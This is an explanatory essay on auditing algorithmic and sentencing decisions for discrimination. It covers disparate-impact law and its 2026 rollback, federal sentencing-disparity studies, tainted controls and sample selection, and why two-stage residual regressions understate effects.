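State insurance laws commonly ban "unfair" discrimination, which usually means charging different prices to people with the same expected costs. Under that definition, insurers can lawfully base prices on an attribute that predicts claims unless the state specifically bans its use, as California does with sex in car insurance. An attribute's predictive value can therefore make it legally relevant, unlike in the pension case.

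Disparate treatment means treating somebody worse because of a protected trait. It covers both rules that name the trait and decision-makers who deliberately use a stand-in for it. It is the concept in discrimination law closest to reliance, but a model trained on past decisions may rely on race through postcodes without anybody intending it. A plaintiff might then struggle to prove disparate treatment.

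Disparate impact doctrine covers rules that look neutral. It goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). As the lawyers de Kervor and Levine describe the case, Black employees challenged a company that required a high-school diploma and aptitude tests for better-paid jobs, and they won without proof that the company chose those requirements to exclude them. Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991.

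A disparate-impact employment claim has up to three steps. The workers must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and a business necessity. The workers can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's legal advisers, requires the alternative to cause less disparate impact and serve the employer's valid purpose equally well.

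Suppose a warehouse hires only people with diplomas, which 80% of Group A applicants have but only 50% of Group B applicants. The requirement fails at the second step if people without diplomas do the job just as well, and passes if diploma holders do it better. Even then, it will probably fail at the third step if a one-hour practical test selects equally good workers with a smaller gap in pass rates, such as 75% for Group A and 68% for Group B. Whether the employer may use the diploma depends on evidence about job performance, which a log of hiring decisions does not contain.

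The same questions arise with software. *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*, a summary by the law firm Frost Brown Todd, describes a $2.5 million settlement between Massachusetts and a student lender in July 2025. The state's attorney general alleged that the company's lending practices harmed Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. One practice was giving its AI models the "cohort default rate", a federal figure for how often a college's former students default on their loans. No law forbids this input by name, and it may help predict repayment. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the company could justify using it.

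### Disparate impact in late 2026

Federal agencies would be unlikely to bring a case like that now, because Executive Order 14281, from April 2025, directs them to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court, so its effect has varied with the setting.

The law on credit has changed most. A regulation dating from 1977 stated that Congress intended an "effects test" for lending, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes that regulation, removed the test effective 21 July 2026. Its new rule states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Courts may yet disagree. *Trump Administration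 Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a lawsuit by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association on 29 October. It is the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

In employment, disparate-impact doctrine is written into the statute, and workers can still sue. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has stopped investigating on this basis, despite an objection from its only Democratic appointee that AI hiring tools can contain "inherent biases" (Epstein Becker Green, *The Death of Disparate Impact*). In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel found the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional, but its opinion does not have the force of law and employers can still be liable (Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate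 Impact Liability*, 2026). In October the EEOC also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal histories (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026), which leaves employers with less official help in deciding when a conviction is relevant to a job.

The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under housing law in 2015. The housing department, HUD (2026), proposed in January to remove its own disparate-impact regulations and leave the question to the courts. The proposal was still pending in August, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gave up disparate-impact claims that month.

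Some states have gone the other way. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted rules that apply disparate impact to employment, housing, lending and other areas (Sheppard Mullin, *New Jersey AG Announces Comprehensive Disparate Impact Rules*). The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued, arguing that the rules push lenders to make race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

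That argument is central to the wider dispute. The FTC objects that almost any policy affects groups differently, and the Justice Department believes the EEOC's guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race. The business-necessity defence partly addresses these objections, because a disparity alone does not make a justified rule unlawful. A lender can also replace a college's default rate with the applicant's own repayment history without considering anyone's race in an individual decision. But a lender who compares several models and picks the one with the smallest racial gap has used race in designing the system, and there is real disagreement about whether the law should encourage that.

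The rollback makes the difference between disparity and reliance matter more to an auditor. Federal agencies are now much less likely to act on an audit that finds only a disparity, though it may still be useful under state law or in a private lawsuit. Husch Blackwell's lawyers note that courts still accept statistics, and comparisons between similar people, as evidence of intent or of unlawful proxies.

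### California's Racial Justice Act

Criminal defendants have rarely succeeded with statistics alone. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court required proof of intentional discrimination in the defendant's own case, so evidence of a pattern across the system was not enough. California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 rejects that approach in state courts. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) describes two kinds of statistical claim under the Act, one about charges and one about sentences.

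For the sentencing claim, a defendant has to show that their sentence was more severe than those of similarly situated people of other races in the same county, and that people of the defendant's race received more severe sentences more often. The defendant does not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate, but the prosecution can respond with race-neutral reasons for the difference. To get a hearing, the defendant must present facts that indicate a "substantial likelihood" of a violation. They can also ask the court to order prosecutors to hand over data.

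A disparity among similar cases can therefore support a claim even if nobody has shown why it exists. Such a claim depends heavily on which cases count as similar, but the Act does not specify which factors to control for. It does allow a court to consider evidence that racial profiling affected people's criminal records, which is one way a control that looks legitimate can be flawed.

The claims have been hard to win. Komarla cites a state committee that found only three cases in which a trial court had decided a statistical claim on its merits after a hearing. Courts denied the claim in two of them, rejecting the expert's methods and faulting the defence for not giving examples of people whom prosecutors had charged differently for similar conduct. An auditor who expects to end up in court should probably collect matched examples as well as statistical evidence.

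Komarla also built a tool, Redo.io, that covers 95,000 California prison records. Lawyers can use it to change the definition of a similar case and quickly rerun the analysis. This helps an advocate answer a judge's objections, but it would be risky in an audit. Suppose there is no real gap and an auditor tries 20 independent definitions, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real definitions overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%.

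### What to put in writing before looking at the data

An auditor can avoid this by first settling the definitions in a document that names the decision, who makes it, and the place and period the audit covers. The place and period matter because a lender in New Jersey now faces different rules from those the CFPB enforces, and a loan made in June 2026 came under a different federal regulation from one made in August.

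The auditor should then classify every available input, with a lawyer's help, and record the legal basis for each choice. For a student lender in Massachusetts, part of the list might look like this:

| Input | Legal position | Treatment in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Income and existing debts | Lawful, with an obvious link to repayment | Include in the baseline |
| Race | Forbidden | Test for reliance |
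| Immigration status | Federal rules allow limited use; the state has alleged unlawful harm to non-citizens | Analyse both ways |
| College's default rate | Not forbidden by name; the state has challenged its use | Analyse both ways |
| Missing form in the file | A fact about the records | Check data quality |

When it is disputed whether a lender may use an input, an analyst can run the analysis once with that input in the baseline and once without it, and report both results. Suppose the gap in approval rates is six percentage points without the default rate at the applicant's college and one point with it. Five of those six points then depend on whether the lender may use that rate, which is a legal question that more data on the same loans will not settle.

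The auditor also has to choose the outcome, the groups to compare, the smallest gap that would matter and how to handle missing values. The document should state whether the audit tests for disparate treatment, disparate impact or both, because evidence for one may not establish the other. If the auditor reclassifies an input after seeing the results, the final report should give the reason and show the results under both classifications.

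## What counts as a similar case

After classifying the inputs, an auditor still has to decide which cases to compare. An estimate of disparity depends on which facts are held equal, and this choice can affect the estimate more than the data does. In one set of federal cases from the late 2000s, the median sentence for Black men was about twice that for White men without any controls, but only about 3% longer with the fullest set of controls.

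### One decision or two

In the U.S. Sentencing Commission's 2023 study of more than 300,000 people, Black men's sentences were 13.4% longer than White men's overall, but only 4.7% longer among men sentenced to prison. The gap shrank largely because Black men were less likely to get probation. Hispanic women's sentences were 27.8% longer than White women's overall, but 5.9% shorter among women sentenced to prison.

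Both can be true, because Hispanic women were 29.7% less likely than White women to get probation. An analysis of prison terms not only leaves that difference out but may also compare different sorts of people, as in this invented court, which hears 40 minor and 60 serious cases from each group:

| Outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor cases, probation | 30 people | 10 people |
| Minor cases, 10 months | 10 people | 30 people |
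| Serious cases, 50 months | 60 people | 60 people |
| Average for everyone | 31 months | 33 months |
| Average for people in prison | 44 months | 37 months |

Everyone who went to prison got the same term for the same kind of case. Group B's average term is shorter because it includes the short terms of twenty people imprisoned for minor cases that would have resulted in probation in Group A. Group B therefore seems to do better when only prison terms are compared, although it does worse overall.

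This is sample selection, in which an earlier decision determines which cases an analyst sees, and the cases that get through differ between the groups. Controlling for seriousness would solve the problem in the invented court, but with real files it corrects only for differences that somebody recorded. If Black men need stronger personal circumstances than White men to get probation, and those circumstances aren't in the files, then the Black men in prison will include more people with a good case for leniency. The 4.7% would then understate the gap in how judges set prison terms.

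The Commission also divided prisoners by the length of their sentences. Black men's terms were 6.8% longer than White men's among people who got 18 months or less, 1.3% longer between 18 and 60 months, and about 1% shorter above 60 months. These bands depend on the outcome being studied. If a White man gets 17 months and an otherwise identical Black man gets 20, they fall into different bands and the analysis never compares them. The small differences in the longer bands therefore don't show that judges treat the races alike in serious cases.

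*Estimating Gender Disparities in Federal Criminal Cases* (Starr, 2012) recommends treating sentencing as a single process and including everyone, counting probation as zero months. This choice affects the results in *Judging Judicial Discretion* (Bushway and Piehl, 2001), which studied 14,633 people sentenced in Maryland for a single offence against a person, such as robbery or assault. When Bushway and Piehl analysed the decision to imprison separately from the length of the prison term, Black defendants were 5.3 percentage points more likely to go to prison, and there was no clear difference in the length of prison terms. When they put both decisions into one model with the same controls, Black defendants' sentences were about 11% longer.

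That model was a Tobit regression, which allows for a scale that stops at zero. Two people on probation both have zero months in prison, but one may have come closer to a prison term than the other. The Tobit model estimates this hidden severity, assuming that it follows a bell curve and that the same factors drive the decision to imprison and the length of the term. An ordinary regression on the same people gave a gap of only 4%, which could have been due to chance. Bushway and Piehl argue that a single model is appropriate because guidelines give judges a recommended sentence to adjust up or down. If judges instead decide on prison first and length afterwards, there is reason to prefer the separate results, despite the selection problem.

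### Starting from the arrest

Selection can begin well before sentencing, since the Commission's files cover only convicted people. In *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences*, Rehavi and Starr (2014) linked records from the US Marshals, prosecutors, courts and the Commission to follow 36,659 male citizens from their arrest in fiscal years 2006–2008, mostly for weapons, property, fraud and violent offences. Men who were not charged or not convicted stayed in the analysis and were counted as having no prison time.

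They measured each man's conduct by the offence recorded at arrest, sorted into 134 groups, and then added controls step by step. The table gives their estimates for the median sentence, converted from logarithms to percentages.

| What is held equal | Black men's sentences longer by |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 106% |
| Arrest offence, and whether the investigation had several targets | 40% |
| Also criminal history | 14% |
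| Also age, education and court district | 9% |
| Also whether the first charges carried a mandatory minimum | 4% |
| As above, but using the mandatory minimum recorded at sentencing | 3% (could be chance) |

Most of the raw difference comes from the arrest offence and the criminal record, both of which the law allows judges to consider. The fall from 14% to 9% comes mainly from controlling for the court district, because Black men are more often arrested in districts that sentence everyone harshly. The law gives no general reason for a longer sentence in one district than in another, so controlling for the district removes this disparity from the estimate without justifying it. The 9% is the gap between Black and White men in the same district, while the 14% also includes the disadvantage of being in a harsher district.

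The order in which researchers add variables also affects the result. Arrest offence and criminal history overlap, so whichever is added first is credited with the part of the gap that either could explain. A statement that "the offence explains 60% of the gap" would therefore depend partly on that order.

The last two rows concern mandatory minimums, which are sentences set by Congress that a judge normally can't go below. Black men had 1.75 times the odds of facing a charge that carried one, compared with White men with similar records arrested for similar offences. The chance was 7.5% for an average White arrestee and 12.4% for a comparable Black arrestee. This charging decision could account for more than half of the remaining 9% gap.

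Prosecutors have a lot of discretion over what to charge. Rehavi and Starr give the example of a burglar who had a gun in the car. A prosecutor can allege that the burglary was a crime of violence and that the man carried the gun in connection with it, which adds at least five years to the sentence. A lenient prosecutor can ignore the gun and charge only the burglary. Two burglars who did the same thing can therefore be convicted of different crimes, and a researcher who compares people convicted of the same crime will put them in different groups.

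The charge may be a tainted variable, meaning a control that looks legitimate but reflects earlier unequal treatment. If prosecutors charge Black men more severely for the same conduct, comparing only defendants with the same charge hides the effect of that disparity on sentences.

Rehavi and Starr also found a racial gap in how long comparable men stayed in prison, but not in whether they went there. The Commission's 2023 study found nearly the reverse. The two studies cover different years and crimes and use different controls, so both may be right about the people they studied.

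### The argument over the presumptive sentence

Most federal studies control for the presumptive sentence, which is usually the bottom of the guideline range, adjusted for any statutory minimum or maximum. In *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (2013), Starr and Rehavi objected that this figure results from charging, plea bargaining and fact-finding, all of which involve discretion. Controlling for it excludes from the estimate any disparity that arose in those stages. The US Sentencing Commission had also controlled for whether the judge went above or below the guideline range, which excludes disparity in part of the judge's own decision.

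Schmitt, Reedt and Blackwell (2013), three members of the Commission's research staff, replied in *Why Judges Matter at Sentencing* that a judge must by law calculate and consider the guideline range, so a model without it misdescribes sentencing. They also pointed out that the range reflects more than the charge, because judges must count related conduct that prosecutors did not charge. The Commission adopted this rule partly to correct for uneven charging.

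Their criticism of arrest offences is stronger. A small fraud and a huge one get the same arrest code, as do a gang's leader and its most junior member. Federal prosecutors often help to plan arrests, so their influence may begin before the arrest. The researchers could match only 68% of cases across the four agencies, and their main analysis of charging left out drug and immigration crimes, which made up more than 60% of the federal caseload.

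Some of these points have partial answers. For about half of their sample, Rehavi and Starr could add details from the arresting officers' notes, such as guns, drugs or child victims. Adding them left the gap in that group at about 6%. In a broader sample that included drug cases, the gap was nearly 13%, and controlling for mandatory minimums at sentencing cut it roughly in half. These results don't rule out differences in conduct that neither the codes nor the notes recorded.

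Each side also accused the other of using a weak model. The Commission's regression accounted for over 60% of the variation in sentences, compared with about 33–36% (adjusted) for its critics' regressions. Starr and Rehavi (2013), in *On Estimating Disparity and Inferring Causation*, replied that a model containing the presumptive sentence will predict the sentence well, but that including it means "controlling for too much". They are right that a good fit doesn't show that the controls are the right ones. This is also true of the first-stage model in the two-stage method, which fits closely.

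Much of the disagreement goes away once two questions are separated. The Commission's approach suits the question of whether judges treat people with the same guideline calculation alike, while Starr and Rehavi's suits the question of whether people who did the same thing receive the same punishment. Controlling for whether a sentence falls outside the guideline range is hard to defend for either question, because whether to go outside the range is a large part of what judges decide. Schmitt and colleagues themselves report that the racial gap grows substantially without this control, which they attribute to White men being far more likely to get a reduction on the judge's own initiative.

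What a control measures can also change over time. The Commission's estimate of the sentencing gap between Black and White men rose from 5.5% in the period before *Booker* made the guidelines advisory to 19.5% in the years after late 2007. Starr and Rehavi found no such rise among men arrested for the same offences. They found that the racial gap in guideline offence levels had shrunk, which alone could produce an apparent increase in the sentencing gap.

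Suppose two men, one from Group A and one from Group B, do the same thing. In the first year, the prosecutors' choices lead to a sentencing range that starts at 50 months for the man from Group A and 60 for the man from Group B, and the judge gives each the bottom of his range. A regression that controls for the range shows no gap. In the second year, prosecutors treat two such men alike, so both ranges start at 50 months, but the judge still gives the man from Group A 50 months and the man from Group B 60. The regression now shows a ten-month gap, although the sentences have not changed.

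In *Racial Disparities Under the Federal Sentencing Guidelines*, Fischman and Schanzenbach (2012) offer another explanation for the rise, which they found mainly in cases where mandatory minimums were more likely to bind. When judges gained more freedom to be lenient, they could use that freedom less often for minority defendants, because more of those defendants faced a mandatory minimum.

### What the guidelines recommend and what judges add

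Bushway and Piehl wanted to isolate what judges did with their discretion (including any plea deals they approved), so they deliberately held the recommended sentence equal. Maryland's guidelines were voluntary and its ranges were wide, which left judges plenty of room. The model was:

log(actual sentence) = a + log(recommended sentence) + effects of race, age, gender and so on

One model treats the middle of the guideline range as the recommended sentence. Instead of estimating a coefficient for the recommended sentence, it subtracts it from the actual sentence and is fitted to the difference. This model estimated that sentences were about 20% longer for Black defendants than for White defendants, compared with 11% when the model instead controlled for the type of crime and the scores for criminal history and offence severity.

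The difference arises because judges can give a long record more weight than the guidelines do. Suppose the guidelines recommend 24 months for a short record and 60 for a long one, but judges actually give 20 and 70. In a regression fitted to the judges' decisions, the estimated effect of a long record is 50 months, so both sentences look normal. Subtracting the recommendation from each sentence shows that people with long records got ten months more than recommended and people with short records got four months less. If Black defendants are more likely to have long records, this extra weight produces a racial gap.

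This seems to have happened in Maryland. Judges tended to exceed the recommendation for people with high scores, who were more often Black. When Bushway and Piehl added the scores to the model alongside the recommendation, the gap fell from about 20% to 14%. They say nobody should assume that the extra weight on long records is justified, but they don't claim it is discrimination.

The two-stage method assumes something close to this, because its baseline is judges' actual practice. A habit that most judges share therefore produces no outcome flags.

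Researchers who agree on the controls can still disagree about how to interpret the difference those controls explain. In *Federal Criminal Sentencing*, Topaz, Ning and colleagues (2023) analysed over half a million federal sentences from 2006 to 2020. Black defendants' sentences were about 19 months longer than White defendants' on average, and demographic factors and elements of the guidelines accounted for nearly 17 of those months. The researchers treat the 17 months as evidence of the system's disparate impact, though others might consider them justified and only the remaining two suspicious. They also found 14 districts where a significant difference remained for minority defendants after controls, which they consider evidence of possible unequal treatment by judges, prosecutors or defence lawyers.

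The guidelines and statutes are also open to dispute. Justice Roundtable's *USSC Report on Racial Disparity Is Flawed and Being Misused* (2018), a fact sheet from an advocacy coalition, argues that the Commission's model ignores the racial effect of unsound rules. Under the best-known rule of this kind, in force until 2010, 50 grams of crack triggered the same ten-year minimum as 5,000 grams of powder cocaine, and most people sentenced for crack were Black. A regression that controls for the minimum treats the whole effect of that rule as explained.

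### A drug weight that moved with the law

In 2010, Congress raised the crack threshold from 50 to 280 grams. This gave Tuttle (2025), in *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing*, an unusually good way to check whether recorded drug weights were reliable. Weights tend to cluster at round numbers for innocent reasons, but almost nobody had a recorded weight just above 280 grams before the change. A cluster there afterwards would suggest that somebody was responding to the new threshold.

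Before 2010, about 0.5% of crack cases had a recorded weight of 280–290 grams. After the change, that share rose by 3.3 percentage points overall. It rose by 1.35 points for White defendants and by 3.44 points for Black and Hispanic defendants. The later period included only 544 White defendants, so Tuttle checked whether chance could have produced a racial difference this large. A difference this large appeared in six of 500 random simulations with no true difference.

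The legal weight can differ from the amount police find on a person. A prosecutor can use an informant's testimony to add past sales, or attribute a whole group's drugs to one member. Tuttle compared records from one stage to the next to find out where the extra weight came from. The police seizure records had no pile-up at 280 grams, but the prosecutors' case files did, and roughly 20–30% of prosecutors accounted for it. After a 2013 Supreme Court decision required stronger proof of facts that trigger a mandatory minimum, the share of cases at 280–290 grams in the prosecutors' files fell from 9.1% in 2011–2013 to 6.8% in 2014–2016.

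The share of cases above 290 grams did not fall, as it should have if these defendants really had far more than 280 grams and prosecutors recorded only what they needed. The missing cases seem to come mostly from the range between 50 and 280 grams. Before 2010, recorded weights in the 60–280 gram range were distributed almost identically for White defendants and for Black and Hispanic defendants, so a difference in the amounts people dealt in is an unlikely explanation.

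The prosecutors' reasons are less certain. The racial difference was larger in states where people more often searched Google for a racial slur, which Tuttle treats as suggestive evidence of prejudice. A correlation across states cannot establish any individual prosecutor's motive, and the prosecutors' files do not record the defendant's race.

Drug weight is about as clear a legally relevant factor as an auditor could find, and it was still tainted. Suppose a man dealt 200 grams but his file records 280. The recorded weight brings a ten-year minimum, so the first-stage model of the two-stage method would predict a sentence of about ten years. If he gets ten years, the method will not flag the unequal treatment, because the inflated weight has already raised the predicted sentence.

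### Tainted inputs in automated systems

Arrest counts, credit scores and earlier fraud flags resemble drug weights because each reflects a decision somebody made before the number reached the software. An audit that holds these numbers equal may miss the effect of that decision.

Arrest counts are the closest parallel. Suppose a risk assessment tool adds five points for each previous arrest. People in Group B have two more arrests than people in Group A on average, one because they committed more offences and one because police patrol their neighbourhoods more heavily. There are then three ways to measure the gap in scores:

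- Among people with the same number of arrests, it is 0 points.
- Among people who committed the same offences, it is 5 points.
- Among everyone, it is 10 points.

An auditor can't calculate the middle figure, because nobody has a full record of who committed which offences, but it lies between the other two. More generally, let p be the points per arrest, t Group B's extra arrests due to unequal policing, c its extra arrests due to conduct, and d any points that the tool adds to Group B for the same number of arrests. The gap is then d among people with the same number of arrests, d + pt among people with the same conduct, and d + pt + pc among everyone. The middle gap lies between the others as long as neither t nor c is negative. If Group B committed fewer offences, c would be negative, and even the gap among everyone would be smaller than the middle one.

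An earlier fraud flag can be worse, because the agency that uses it may also have created it. Suppose a benefits agency has 1,000 claimants in Group A and 1,000 in Group B, and has overpaid 5% of each group. It investigates 100 people from Group A and 300 from Group B, chosen at random, and finds about five overpayments in Group A and 15 in Group B. If the next version of its software treats a past finding of overpayment as a warning sign, Group B will have three times as many warnings, although both groups were overpaid equally often. Comparing people with the same number of past findings would show no disparity.

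Whether similar applicants must have the same credit score is harder to decide. A missed payment in a credit file usually did happen, unlike some of the drug weight in a prosecutor's file. But a borrower whom an earlier lender overcharged had larger instalments and so was more likely to miss one, which means an accurate record can still reflect unequal treatment. Whether to control for the score depends on what the auditor is investigating. The score belongs in the baseline if the audit tests how one lender treats applicants who pose the same risk. If the audit tests whether the credit system as a whole disadvantages one group, controlling for the score hides much of that disadvantage.

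The auditor should also look for fields the system created while handling the case. A lender's log might record that the software sent an application to manual review, which often leads to a refusal. Comparing only applications that went to review, or adding the review field as a control, repeats the Commission's mistake of controlling for whether the judge left the guideline range. Such a field is part of the decision, so the auditor should test it as an outcome.

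### People who never reach the log

An automated system's log can suffer from sample selection just as court files do. A lender's website may run a quick eligibility check and discourage some visitors from applying, so they never appear in the log of applications. Suppose 100 people from each group visit the site, half with strong finances and half with weak ones, and the check turns away 40 of the weak applicants from Group B and nobody else. The lender then decides as follows:

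| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants approved | 45 of 50 | 33 of 50 |
| Weak applicants approved | 15 of 50 | 3 of 10 |
| Approval rate in the log | 60% | 60% |
| Approval rate among all visitors | 60% | 36% |

Approval rates in the log are equal for the two groups, but strong applicants from Group B are much more likely to be refused than strong applicants from Group A. The early check removed so many weak applicants from Group B that those who remained should have had a higher approval rate than those from Group A. If the log records applicants' finances, the auditor can compare strong applicants across the two groups and find the problem. Without those records, the auditor could wrongly take the equal rates as evidence of equal treatment.

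Loose screening can hide unequal treatment, just as strict screening can. If a fraud team investigates Group B on weaker suspicion, its case log will contain more innocent or trivial cases from that group. Equal penalties per case would then suggest that Group B is treated more harshly, because its cases are milder on average.

### Remedies from sentencing research

Starting from an earlier stage carries over well. A lender's auditor can begin with everyone who visited the website and count those who never applied as people without a loan, much as Rehavi and Starr's analysis included men whom prosecutors never charged. The auditor should then test each step separately, because the 36% in the example combines the eligibility check with the lending decision. The drawbacks that the Commission's staff described also carry over. Early records are often coarse, and some may be impossible to match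 to later ones. The record of a web visit might contain only a postcode and a loan amount.

Reporting results under several sets of controls extends the two-way analysis of disputed inputs, and it takes less work because it needs only data the auditor already has. The table should have one row for each set of controls, starting with facts fixed before anyone made a decision and moving to facts that the system or its operators produced. Each row should state which comparison it makes. The auditor should specify the rows beforehand, in the same document that classifies the inputs. In the arrest example, if the rows could be chosen afterwards, the agency would report a gap of zero and its critics would report a gap of ten points, and both calculations would be correct.

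Missing data need a different remedy. About 10% of the men in Rehavi and Starr's sample had no recorded criminal history, mostly because they were never convicted. The main estimates filled the gaps with values from similar men. As a check, the researchers assumed that all the Black men with missing records had the worst possible history and all the White men with missing records had the best, then reversed the assumption. The racial gap in sentences ranged from about 5% to 12%, so no assumption about the missing records could have removed it. An auditor can do the same with blank fields in a log, but the range will be too wide to be useful if a large share of the values is missing.

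Tuttle's approach may work even better for software than for courts. Automated systems use many thresholds, such as an income limit for a benefit or a minimum score for a loan, and operators change them fairly often. Where a loan officer or caseworker enters the figures by hand, an auditor can check whether recorded values begin to cluster on one side of a new threshold, and whether they do so more for one group. Applicants may also be adjusting their own figures, so the auditor needs an earlier record for comparison, such as a payslip, just as Tuttle used police seizure records for crack.

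## What the second-stage coefficient measures

The two-stage method first uses the controls alone to predict a baseline decision, then estimates the effects of race and other attributes from the variation the controls leave unexplained. Its estimates differ from those of a single regression that includes the controls and attributes together whenever an attribute is correlated with the controls. The two-stage estimates are usually too small, and when several attributes are tested, one that had no effect can appear to have one.

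### Deriving the shortfall

Let Y be the outcome, such as a sentence or a risk score, X a legally relevant factor and Z a legally irrelevant attribute. Rescale X and Z so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and write ρ for the correlation between them. Suppose that

Y = bX + cZ + e

where e is noise unrelated to X or Z. The auditor wants to know c.

The first stage regresses Y on X alone. When X is one unit higher, Z is ρ units higher on average, so the slope comes out as b + cρ instead of b. The extra cρ is really an effect of Z. What remains is:

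Y − (b + cρ)X = cZ − cρX + e

The second stage regresses this remainder on Z. The first term contributes c to the slope. The second contributes −cρ × ρ, because X is ρ units higher on average when Z is one unit higher. The result is:

second-stage slope = c − cρ² = c(1 − ρ²)

The method recovers 91% of the true effect at a correlation of 0.3, 75% at 0.5, 36% at 0.8 and 19% at 0.9. A larger sample does not increase these percentages.

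With many controls, ρ² becomes the share of the variation in Z that the controls jointly predict, so adding controls can increase the shortfall. A lender's log may hold hundreds of inputs that together predict an applicant's race quite well, and a two-stage audit of that log could miss most of a large effect.

The margin of error is also wrong. If the effect is small relative to the noise, a correlation of 0.6 shrinks the coefficient to 64% of its true size, but it shrinks the standard error that ordinary software reports only to 80% of the one from a single regression. The ratio of the coefficient to its standard error, which determines statistical significance, therefore falls by a fifth, and the auditor needs about 56% more cases to make up for it.

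In this simple setting the method at least gets the direction right, and if c is zero, the second-stage slope is zero on average.

### A worked example

Suppose a risk assessment system scores 100 people from Group A and 100 from Group B. Twenty people in Group A and 80 in Group B have long criminal records, for which the system may lawfully add points. It also adds 10 points to everyone in Group B.

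The first-stage model uses only the records. Eighty of the 100 people with long records are in Group B, so people with long records get an average of 8 extra points because of their group. The model includes those 8 points in the baseline for a long record and, by the same arithmetic, 2 points in the baseline for a short one.

| | People | Points added for group | Amount in the baseline | Left over |
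|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B, long record | 80 | 10 | 8 | +2 |
| Group A, long record | 20 | 0 | 8 | −8 |
| Group B, short record | 20 | 10 | 2 | +8 |
| Group A, short record | 80 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The average residual is +3.2 points for Group B and −3.2 for Group A, so the two-stage gap is 6.4 points, although the system added 10. Because the correlation between group and record is 0.6, the gap can also be calculated as 10 × (1 − 0.6²) = 6.4. The ten invented defendants in the first section's table divide in the same proportions, so the two-stage method would give about 1.3 months for their two-month gap.

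Flags have a similar problem. Suppose the scores also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10, and the rule aims to flag the top 10% in each record category. The cut-off is then about 13.8 points above the baseline, which gives these flag rates:

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long record | 1.5% | 11.9% | about 8 |
| Short record | 5.7% | 28.1% | about 5 |
| Everyone | 4.9% | 15.1% | about 3 |

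Among people with the same kind of record, the rule flags Group B five to eight times as often as Group A. The overall ratio is only about three because most people in Group B have long records, for which the baseline already includes most of the added points. A second-stage model that leaves out the records can estimate only the overall ratio.

### How the method can accuse the wrong attribute

Now suppose there are two irrelevant attributes, belonging to Group B and living in a rural area. Each has a correlation of 0.5 with the length of a person's record, but they are uncorrelated with each other. The system adds 10 points for each standard deviation of Group B membership and adds nothing for living in a rural area.

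The first-stage slope for the record is too steep by 10 × 0.5 = 5. The remainder therefore contains 10 × (Group B) − 5 × (record), and the second-stage coefficients are:

Group B: 10 − 5 × 0.5 = 7.5

rural: 0 − 5 × 0.5 = −2.5

An auditor would wrongly conclude that the system favours rural people. Rural people have longer records on average, so the inflated baseline predicts scores that are too high for them, and their actual scores look lenient. If they had shorter records, with a correlation of −0.5, the coefficient would be +2.5 and the system would seem to penalise them. The second-stage model in the 2022 sentencing study contained dozens of attributes, and any of its coefficients could include this kind of error.

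False alarms can occur even when no irrelevant attribute has any effect, if the flag rule works better for some types of case than for others. A group with more cases in the longest guideline ranges, where Meyer and colleagues found more flags, would get more flags even if judges treated everyone alike. *Are your covariates under control?* (2018) describes a related problem in genetics, where reshaping residuals into a bell curve can bring back the influence of control variables that researchers had just removed.

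### The same error in other fields

Geneticists have often tested whether a DNA variant affects a trait by first adjusting the trait for other characteristics and then comparing the remainder with the variant. This underestimates the variant's effect by 10% if the squared correlation between the variant and one of those characteristics is 0.1, and by half if it is 0.5. The shortcut does little harm in many genetic studies because individual variants often have almost no correlation with the other characteristics, but race and criminal history are much more likely to be correlated.

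One remedy in genetics is to keep the two stages but include the controls in both. *A rank-based normalization method with the fully adjusted full-stage procedure* (2020) calls this procedure "fully adjusted". *Whole-Genome Sequencing Analysis of Human Metabolome in Multi-Ethnic Populations* (2023) used it to relate 1,666 substances in the body to up to 15.7 million genetic variants.

Accounting researchers have used residuals much as the sentencing study does. They predict a company's accounting adjustments from ordinary business factors, treat the unexplained part as a possible sign of manipulation, and then look for company characteristics that predict it. Chen, Hribar and Melessa (2018) showed in *Incorrect Inferences When Using Residuals as Dependent Variables* that the usual version of this procedure gives biased coefficients and standard errors, which can hide real effects or suggest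 false ones. The bias was significant in many of the settings they examined.

Masschelein's *Generated Independent*, a teaching page based on their paper, tests the remedies on simulated data in which the true effect is 1. In one sample, a single regression gave 1.29 and the two-stage method gave 0.94. Repeating the control in the second stage, or removing its influence from both the outcome and the attribute, brought the two-stage estimate back to 1.29. In another set of 1,000 simulations, with an extra correlated variable in the second stage only, the two-stage estimate was too high, averaging 1.10. It was statistically significant in 21% of samples, against 17% for the single regression, so a higher rate of significant results did not indicate the better method.

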